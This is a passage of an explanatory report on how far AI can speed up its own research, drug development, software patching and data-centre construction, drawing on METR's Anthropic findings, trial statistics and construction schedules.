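To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Anthropic engineers' report that AI made them four times as productive. They compare this with early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and spread the gain over the 16 points by which models improved since then. This gives about 9% per point, even with a fourfold figure that is very probably too high. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop adds to progress but would slow down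 without more people or chips.

The gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the threshold may also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calibration assumes while algorithms improve at the same rate, each unit of research produces less progress.

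### Computing power, data and judgment

An AI system could propose a thousand changes to a model's design in an afternoon, but testing each one usually means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Additional ideas help less once all the available chips are in use. AI could get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments or designing ones that need less computing, but an attempt to measure how easily researchers' labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

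Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. There is some evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5 times at small scales. In an extreme case, better algorithms would help only if a company also had more computing power for training, and capability would stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. But researchers may have found so many algorithms that suit large models because their budgets were growing and they had little reason to look for others. A company with a fixed supply of chips would look for different ones. World AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3 times a year, and sustaining that growth depends on building more data centres.

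Data can be another bottleneck. Filtering poor text out of a training set may give a large gain, but most of that gain comes only once. Researchers may be able to keep producing useful practice problems for models, and AI could help design them. Human labour remains a limit wherever AI lacks the judgment to choose what to work on.

AI could also speed up part of the research and then run out of easy gains. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum possible speed, no improvement can more than double it. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computing, cutting one's use by a factor of 100 reduces the total by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary growth spurts, with the largest gains where results are easy to check. For example, a computer can immediately measure a reduction in the computing needed to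 run a finished model. A new model architecture is harder to evaluate, since its advantages may not show until somebody trains a large model with it.

An acceleration in AI progress might stay narrow. AI could improve rapidly at mathematics, coding and optimising algorithms, which is enough for it to keep speeding up its own development, without getting much better at running a warehouse or advising a patient. Hanson bets that even an explosion in mathematical and coding ability would take decades to spread through the economy. He thinks people who are good at these subjects mostly have better brain hardware, rather than general tricks that an AI could reuse elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could spill over into other areas, since a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from very little data, which would help with almost every task.

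### Capability and efficiency

In many models of an intelligence explosion, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this assumption implausible, because no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks.

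A self-sustaining acceleration needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at what it can already do, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

For each, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of doublings that one doubling of research input produces. The loop can sustain itself only if both returns are above one. The efficiency return is

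$$\frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research labour}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed task while research staff grew about 2.4 times. The capability return is 3.45, which counts doublings in the maximum amount of research possible with unlimited computing, given the tasks AI still cannot do.

To estimate that return, Tadepalli combines METR's measurements of the length of task AI can handle with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this estimate, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This assumes that length determines whether AI can do a task, which is doubtful when a short task calls for unusual judgment. The data on OpenAI's everyday research discussed earlier also suggest that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. Still, the capability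 return could fall by two thirds and stay above one, while the efficiency return is only just above one.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them. The ranges were chosen to cover disagreements in the literature, so this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

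Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on computing for experiments and training, so it tests whether AI labour can replace human labour, not whether a laboratory has enough chips to try the resulting ideas. Tadepalli's result and the lower estimate by Cunningham and colleagues can both be true, because Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if historical trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it does so at its recent strength.

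### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November report is the most direct evidence that the loop is getting stronger. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed employees. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

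The finding that the pace has doubled is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. An earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest unreleased models. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

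The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster. Hanson lists other possible explanations, including a one-time jump, training aimed at the benchmarks, and a shift of computing towards reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to a new method, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

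METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But the company's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

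In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence. But even if they were right, they would be consistent with the company as a whole working only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work becomes 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole becomes about twice as fast. That 45% could easily include waiting for training runs to finish.

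METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computing or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it has little confidence in the conclusion. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

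### Text, persuasion and false content

AI can produce text far faster than people can read it. A typical adult takes about eight minutes to read a 2,000-word report, so a thousand would take nearly 140 hours. A second AI could summarise the reports, but readers would then have to trust the summaries, which some cannot accept. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that if AI produced thousands of important results, mathematicians would properly evaluate even 10% of them any time soon.

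Messages that people pass on to each other can spread much faster than any single organisation could send them through meetings or letters. If everyone who sees a post passes it to two new people within an hour, the twentieth round alone reaches about a million people. In practice, growth slows as people lose interest or the post reaches people who have already seen it. AI can write hundreds of versions of a post and learn which one people share most, though it can't make people more curious.

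Clicks and shares provide feedback on a message, much as tests do on software. They arrive within minutes and are easy to count, but they measure whether the message spreads, not whether it is true. Checking a claim may take a phone call, a document or a visit. A careful newsroom has to wait for that check, while someone who doesn't care about accuracy can adjust a message as fast as the clicks and shares come in.

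False stories spread faster than true ones on Twitter even before generative AI existed. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 stories and found that true ones took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at similar rates, so the difference came mainly from what people chose to share. This makes it hard to predict how much harm a large increase in AI-written falsehoods would do. If readers' attention is the limiting factor, new false articles may mostly compete with one another.

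AI can also persuade people quickly. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The conversations used facts to correct a false belief, so the result doesn't show that AI could spread one as easily. The participants had also agreed to take part. Outside a study, an AI can talk to a million people at once without anyone recruiting and training campaigners, but each person still has to choose to start the conversation and stay in it.

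### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI can speed up one half of a process more than the other, as it does with security flaws. An AI system looking for a flaw can try many inputs on its own copy of a program, and a crash immediately shows that something is wrong. Thousands of copies of the AI system can search different programs at once. This helps explain why AI has found so many flaws that people had missed.

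A repair takes more steps. The program's maintainers have to confirm the report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. If other companies have built the program into their products, each must release its own update. Then the owners have to install the update. A hospital may delay to test it with its scanners first, and a small business may not know that it uses the affected program at all.

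In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers around the world where the fix had not been installed.

Updating the last few copies of a program can take a long time. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive an update each month, about 156,000 of an original 10 million are still vulnerable after six months. Publishing a fix can make the delay more dangerous, since attackers may learn from it what was wrong with the old version. If AI shortens that work from weeks to hours, a month's delay in installing the fix becomes much riskier.

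AI can help defenders with almost every step, including writing the fix and testing it against other software. Maintainers would still fall behind if reports arrived faster than they could approve repairs. Automatic updates remove much of the delay in getting fixes to phones and web browsers, and an online service can protect all its users by changing its own servers. But some industrial controllers and older medical devices cannot receive updates, so fixing them means making a replacement, sending someone to install it and finding a time when the machine can be switched off.

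## Medicine and the time experiments take

An AI system can try 240 versions of a software fix in a day, but a company testing a drug to prevent heart attacks has to wait until enough trial participants have had one. Drug development combines work that AI already does well, such as designing molecules, with waits that depend on how fast cells grow and how often people fall ill.

### From target to patient

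Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Researchers choose a target, design a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in cells and animals. They then test it in people in three phases. In phase 1, they check safety and dose, usually in fewer than 100 people. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

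The table's figures for the three phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The usual time for finding a candidate comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. The review times are the FDA's targets for new kinds of drug, counted from when it accepts an application.

| Stage | Usual time | Share that moves on | What AI could shorten | What is hard to shorten |
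|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 3 to 5 years | – | Choosing the target, designing the molecule | Growing cells, watching animals |
| Phase 1 | Several months | About 70% | Choosing doses, paperwork | How long the body takes to respond to and clear the drug |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Finding suitable patients | How fast the disease responds |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Recruitment, choice of hospitals, data handling | Waiting for illness or death, finding rare harms |
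| FDA review | 6 or 10 months | – | Writing and checking the application | Inspecting factories, reaching a decision |

By these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. For 2011 to 2020, CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* gives success rates of 5.7% for conventional small molecules and 9.1% for biologics (drugs made from living cells, such as antibodies). *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says regulators approve around 12% of candidates. Much of the disagreement is about Phase 3. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo gives an average Phase 3 success rate of 57.8%, which raises the share of drugs that get through all three phases to 13%.

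Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by Brian O'Dwyer, a president at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies. The three phases seem to need only six or seven years. Part of the extra time goes on recruitment, which rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months per trial. More of it passes between trials, when a company studies the results, decides whether to go on and prepares the next trial. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025.

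This time might be the easiest for AI to save, because it doesn't depend on how quickly patients' bodies respond. AI could search medical records for suitable patients, or draft the plan for a Phase 3 trial while Phase 2 is still running. O'Dwyer expects AI to be most useful for this sort of coordination, although his company sells AI for that purpose.

Faster drug design shortens only part of the development process. If finding a candidate takes four years and clinical development takes ten, an AI that found candidates instantly would cut the total from 14 years to 10, making the whole process 1.4 times as fast.

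### How long a trial has to run

A Phase 3 trial against heart attacks or strokes usually ends when enough patients have had one. Statisticians describe the drug's effect with a hazard ratio, the rate of these events among patients taking the drug divided by the rate among the others. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that the drug prevents a quarter of them. If the two groups are the same size, the number of events a trial needs is about

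$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{(\ln HR)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For a hazard ratio of 0.75, the trial needs about 508 events.

Suppose every 100 patients have a total of three heart attacks or strokes a year. A trial with 5,000 patients then records 150 of these events a year and needs 3.4 years. A trial with 20,000 patients records 600 a year and needs about 10 months. The size of the effect matters even more than the number of patients.

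| Share of events the drug prevents | Events needed | Time with 5,000 patients | Time with 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 3,800 | More than 25 years | More than 6 years |
| 25% | 508 | 3.4 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 88 | 7 months | 2 months |

These times are counted from when every patient has joined. If the company recruits 5,000 patients evenly over 16 months, the 508th event comes about four years after the first patient joins. If it keeps recruiting at the same rate instead of stopping, it reaches 508 events after about three years, with some 11,000 patients, far fewer than 20,000. To finish in ten months it would need many more hospitals taking part from the start, which costs money and uses patients that other trials want.

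Some effects take a fixed time to appear. If a drug starts to prevent dementia only after people have taken it for five years, a trial can't detect the benefit sooner, whether it enrolls 5,000 patients or five million.

Another limit is the number of people needed to detect rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 4,000 people has only a 33% chance of including even one such case. About 30,000 people would have to take it for a 95% chance, and a single case could easily be mistaken for a coincidence. Companies and regulators therefore often discover rare harms only after approval.

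Novartis's trial of pelacarsen shows how long all this can take. The drug, which Ionis invented, lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle in the blood that raises the risk of heart disease and that diet and exercise barely affect. When the trial had enrolled half its patients in August 2021, Ionis' *Lp(a) HORIZON achieves 50% enrollment* (2021) gave 2024 as the estimated completion date. Recruitment ended in July 2022 with 8,325 patients, and Ionis (2022) then expected results in 2025. The results came in September 2026. Bloomberg's *Novartis Drug Fails Key Test for New Heart Disease Approach* reported that pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

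The detailed figures followed in November. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports that 380 patients on pelacarsen (9.1%) and 434 on placebo (10.4%) had a major cardiovascular event. A trial would need about 2,400 events to reliably detect a true reduction of one-eighth, the relative difference between those rates, and this one recorded 814. There is little reason to think a larger trial would have shown a benefit, because among patients who took their injections without interruption, those on pelacarsen did no better than those on placebo. Novartis could not have learned this in 2022 from faster computing unless it had a model of the disease that was more accurate than its scientists' understanding.

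### How AI-designed drugs have done in patients

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the clearest examples of AI speeding up drug design. The disease scars the lungs and is often fatal. Insilico Medicine, the drug's developer, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. According to the developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years.

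In the phase 2a trial, published in 2025, 71 patients in China took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks while staying on their usual drugs, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by 98.4 mL in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. A change of about 80 mL is usually enough for patients to notice. The result is promising, but each group had only about 18 people, so chance could account for some of the difference. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether the drug keeps patients alive longer.

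The Phase 3 trial began treating patients in September 2026. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites will receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and that the trial should run until the end of 2029. That is more than three years, longer than the two or three years AI may have saved Insilico on design. Since each patient is treated for only a year, most of the remaining time presumably goes on recruitment, and better recruitment could save a lot of it.

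Across the industry, AI-discovered drugs have succeeded at well above the historical average rate in Phase 1 trials and at about the average rate in Phase 2. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. With only ten drugs in the Phase 2 sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

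One explanation, from *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the idea behind it. AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates, but it may be no better than people at knowing whether blocking a particular protein will help a patient. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an explanation from Bender and colleagues that is less flattering to AI. They argue that most AI-derived drugs use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely whether or not AI designs the molecule.

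Newer figures don't settle whether AI-developed drugs succeed more often in trials. Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for small companies' AI-enabled drugs over the latest three years, substantially higher than for similar companies' other drugs. Their Phase 2 rate was about the same as their peers', and too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a Phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry, but again from limited data. Insilico's own co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, because too few have completed late-stage trials.

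There have been clear failures too. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a candidate Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial. Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Most drugs fail, so we would expect a few failures even if AI were improving the odds.

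As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill due for an FDA decision in early 2027. But its owner, Takeda, told Reuters that the target came from human genetics and that machine learning helped "polish" the molecule. Approval would therefore be weak evidence that AI can choose targets.

Some improvements in drug design even make trials longer. Generate Biomedicines (2026) used AI to engineer an asthma antibody that patients need only twice a year. In Phase 1, a single dose had effects for at least six months, which took at least six months to confirm. In the two Phase 3 trials, researchers count asthma attacks over 52 weeks.

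### Experiments in the laboratory

Before any trial, researchers need experiments on cells, which also take a minimum amount of time. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, the biologist Niko McCarty notes that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is under seven hours for the bacteria and nearly three weeks for the human cells, regardless of the experimenter's skill. Researchers can sometimes save time by choosing a faster-growing organism, such as the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which doubles every 9.4 minutes.

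AI can produce designs much faster than laboratories can test them. Chai Discovery, a company that designs proteins with AI, says that the drugmaker GSK tested its designs and found molecules that bound to each target it tried. Binding is only the first thing a drug has to do, and laboratories have to make each molecule before they can test it. McCarty put the price of DNA in 2024 at about $0.10 per letter. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, which cost about $300. If an AI designs 10,000 such proteins in an afternoon, the DNA needed to test them costs about $3 million.

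Automated laboratories, where computer-controlled robots move samples and run measurements, could work through the night and test many designs at once. Samples would no longer wait for a person, but cells would still take as long to grow. McCarty doubts that these laboratories will take over lab work soon, because even common experiments often fail for reasons that nobody wrote down. He quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an oily residue it had not been instructed to look for.

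AI advice has not yet clearly made up for a lack of laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. The main endpoint was completing a set of laboratory tasks, and 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did so, which is not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Pooling results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and today's may help more. Trained biologists might also gain more from the same advice, because they could spot mistakes more easily.

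### The Covid-19 vaccines

Design took almost none of the time in the fastest vaccine development in history. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later.

| Step in Moderna's vaccine | Finished in 2020 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Design from the published sequence | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for volunteers | 7 February | 25 |
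| Checks before the first injection | 16 March | 38 |
| Early trials and preparing the large one | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 16 November | 112 |
| Further analysis, FDA review and emergency authorisation | 18 December | 32 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. This slightly understates the value of intelligence. The design was quick only because scientists had spent years working out how to stabilise coronavirus proteins and deliver genetic instructions into cells, and better thinkers might have shortened those years.

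The large trial was quick because the virus was common and the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. With 30,000 volunteers, Moderna needed less than four months to see a clear difference. It would have learned little from a trial of the same size for a disease that was rare that autumn. The trials were also too small to find every rare harm. Two other Covid-19 vaccines could cause a dangerous clotting disorder, but regulators did not learn this until 2021, after millions of people had received them.

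Manufacturing took longer than the table suggests, because companies started making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments had ordered the doses in advance and accepted that they might have to throw them away. Even so, Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make only 50 million doses in 2020, enough for 25 million people. It took about another year to fully vaccinate half the world's population.

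Amodei says regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines in about two months instead of nine. The nine months ran from March, when Moderna gave its first injection, to December. Approval after two months would have come in mid-May, before the large trials began in late July. Regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels in a few dozen volunteers, or infect people deliberately to see whether the vaccine protected them. Either might have been worth it during a pandemic, but regulators would have had much weaker evidence of safety.

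### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He starts from the tenfold increase in major discoveries described earlier. He thinks biologists now make about one such discovery a year, typically a tool such as genome sequencing or a way to reprogramme immune cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress.

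He believes more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries because the same small group of people often makes several, frequently in cheap projects that few others took seriously. If progress depended mainly on long or expensive experiments, we would expect the discoveries to be spread more evenly. This is reasonable evidence that skill matters, but successful researchers also get better laboratories and students, which would produce the same pattern.

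Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to be done in sequence and equipment takes time to build. He is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years' worth in one year.

His list of likely results includes preventing nearly all infectious disease and reducing cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more. The cancer figure is ambitious even for a compressed century. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150.

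Whether the forecast holds for patients as well as for laboratories depends on how long trials take. Amodei expects the time it takes a drug to get from design to patients to fall from today's ten years to about one. Researchers could then make several attempts within the decade, each using the results of the last. If it still took ten years, a drug that AI designed on the first day of the decade would reach patients just as the decade ended. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them and that the pipeline would "get jammed up".

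### Whether trials could become much faster

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so a company needs a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against side effects. A drug with a large effect would need a much smaller study.

Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials easier to run, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if everyone is confident that a drug will work, a company still has to recruit patients, ship the drug and wait for results. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease, and 83.7% of its Phase 3 trials succeed. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only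 two drug candidates are now in late-stage development.

The osteoporosis example is strong evidence that confidence in a drug doesn't by itself shorten trials, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, which is about drugs with larger effects. In the trial example, raising the share of events a drug prevents from 25% to 50% cuts the wait from 3.4 years to seven months. How much AI shortens trials therefore depends largely on whether it finds drugs that work much better or just finds ordinary drugs more reliably. The Phase 2 results so far give little sign that it finds much better drugs.

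Researchers can also save time by measuring something that changes sooner. A surrogate endpoint is a sign, such as a tumour shrinking or cholesterol falling, that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that regulators relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private investment. Shorter trials can therefore affect which diseases companies work on as well as how soon each drug arrives.

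Pelacarsen shows the risk of relying on surrogates. In an earlier trial, the dose that Novartis later used brought lipoprotein(a) below the recommended level in 98% of patients. If regulators had accepted that as proof that the drug worked, doctors might have spent years prescribing a drug that didn't prevent heart attacks. AI could search past trials for better surrogates, but somebody has to show that each one predicts the real outcome. Getting bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis took 12 years, which Teslo blames more on scattered data, poor funding and a slow approval process than on the science. Ageing is the hardest case, and Amodei suggests that reliable biological measures of it may be what research on longer lives needs most.

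Trials can also change course as results come in. In an adaptive trial, researchers decide beforehand when to look at the data, and can then drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid-19 treatments this way. In June 2020, about three months after it began, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They learned this quickly because they counted deaths within 28 days. An adaptive trial of a drug that takes five years to work could avoid the gaps between phases but would still need five years to show the drug's effect.

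For early trials, Teslo would copy Australia, where an ethics committee can usually approve a study and the sponsor only has to notify the regulator. According to her informal interviews with industry leaders, this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Adopting this system would also produce more of the human data that AI needs to design better drugs.

Simulation is the most radical alternative because it could replace some trials altogether. BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen, uses DNA data to simulate the patients in a planned trial. Such firms can finish some simulations in a month or less. In July 2026, BioinvestGPT sent Reuters its predictions for several real trials before the results were known. It got five of the first six right and was wrong about pelacarsen. Publishing predictions in advance is much better evidence than explaining results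 afterwards, but someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time.

An imperfect simulation can still be useful. Suppose 12 of every 100 candidate drugs would succeed in trials, and a simulation correctly predicts the results for five out of six of those that would succeed and five out of six of those that would fail. A company that tested only the predicted successes would run about 25 trial programmes instead of 100 and get 10 successful drugs instead of 12. Its success rate would rise from 12% to about 40%. Each drug would still take as long to test, but running fewer trials would free up patients and money that the company could use to test others.

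Dropping human trials as well would require far more trust. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai in September that scientists have good models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. McCarty points out that biologists often can't even predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium. Checking a simulation's prediction of what a drug does after five years also requires data from people who have taken that drug or a similar one for that long. Old trials and medical records can provide this data for familiar kinds of drug, but it doesn't exist yet for a drug that works in a new way.

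## Power, factories and other construction with today's workforce

Construction should be easier to speed up than a clinical trial, because builders don't have to wait for patients to fall ill. More money and workers often help, but a builder can still wait years for a transformer or a permit, and fixing one of these delays may not shorten the other. The best current evidence comes from AI companies, which have plenty of money and are in a great hurry to build data centres.

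### Scheduling a data centre

Project managers work out a finish date by listing every step, how long it takes and which steps have to come first. A step can start only when the slowest of the steps before it is done, so

$$\text{finish}_j = d_j + \max_{i}\,(\text{finish}_i)$$

where $d_j$ is the length of step $j$ and the maximum runs over every step $i$ that must come before it. Steps off the critical path have slack, the time by which they can slip without delaying the project.

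Suppose an American company wants a data centre that runs on grid power. Its shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most markets, and the average wait for power is four years (Lovely, 2026, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*). Epoch AI assumes that workers then need about five months from a finished roof to first operation to fit out the interior and install the computers. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of the grid's electricity, at 128 weeks, or about 30 months. The other numbers in the table are invented, chosen so that the whole grid connection takes four years.

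| Step | Starts after | Months now | Months with instant design and paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building design | – | 6 | 0 |
| Building permits | Building design | 6 | 0 |
| Shell | Building permits | 21 | 21 |
| Fit-out | Shell | 5 | 5 |
| Grid studies and agreement | – | 15 | 0 |
| Waiting for the transformer | Grid agreement | 30 | 30 |
| Connecting the site | Transformer | 3 | 3 |
| Testing at full power | Fit-out and connection | 2 | 2 |
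| **Whole project** | | **50** | **35** |

The steps add up to 88 months, but the site opens after 50 because work on the building and the grid connection happens at the same time. The building is ready after 38 months, then has no power for another ten. An AI that designed the building and obtained its permits in an afternoon would save a year of work, but the site would still open after 50 months. If the grid studies were instant too, it would open after 35 months, 1.4 times as fast.

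The company could get two thirds of that gain without AI by ordering the transformer on the first day. The grid connection would then be ready after 33 months, the building would become the critical path, and the site would open after 40 months. But if the grid operator refused the connection, the company would have paid for a transformer it couldn't use. With instant paperwork and a transformer already in a warehouse, 28 months of building, fitting out and testing would remain.

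### How fast the largest AI sites went up

Epoch AI dates the stages of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and counts months from the start of land clearing. The capacities cover only computing equipment, not cooling. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

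| Site | Land clearing | First capacity | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put the power capacity of Colossus 2, the largest of the 99 data center sites it tracks, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about 80% of its capacity estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

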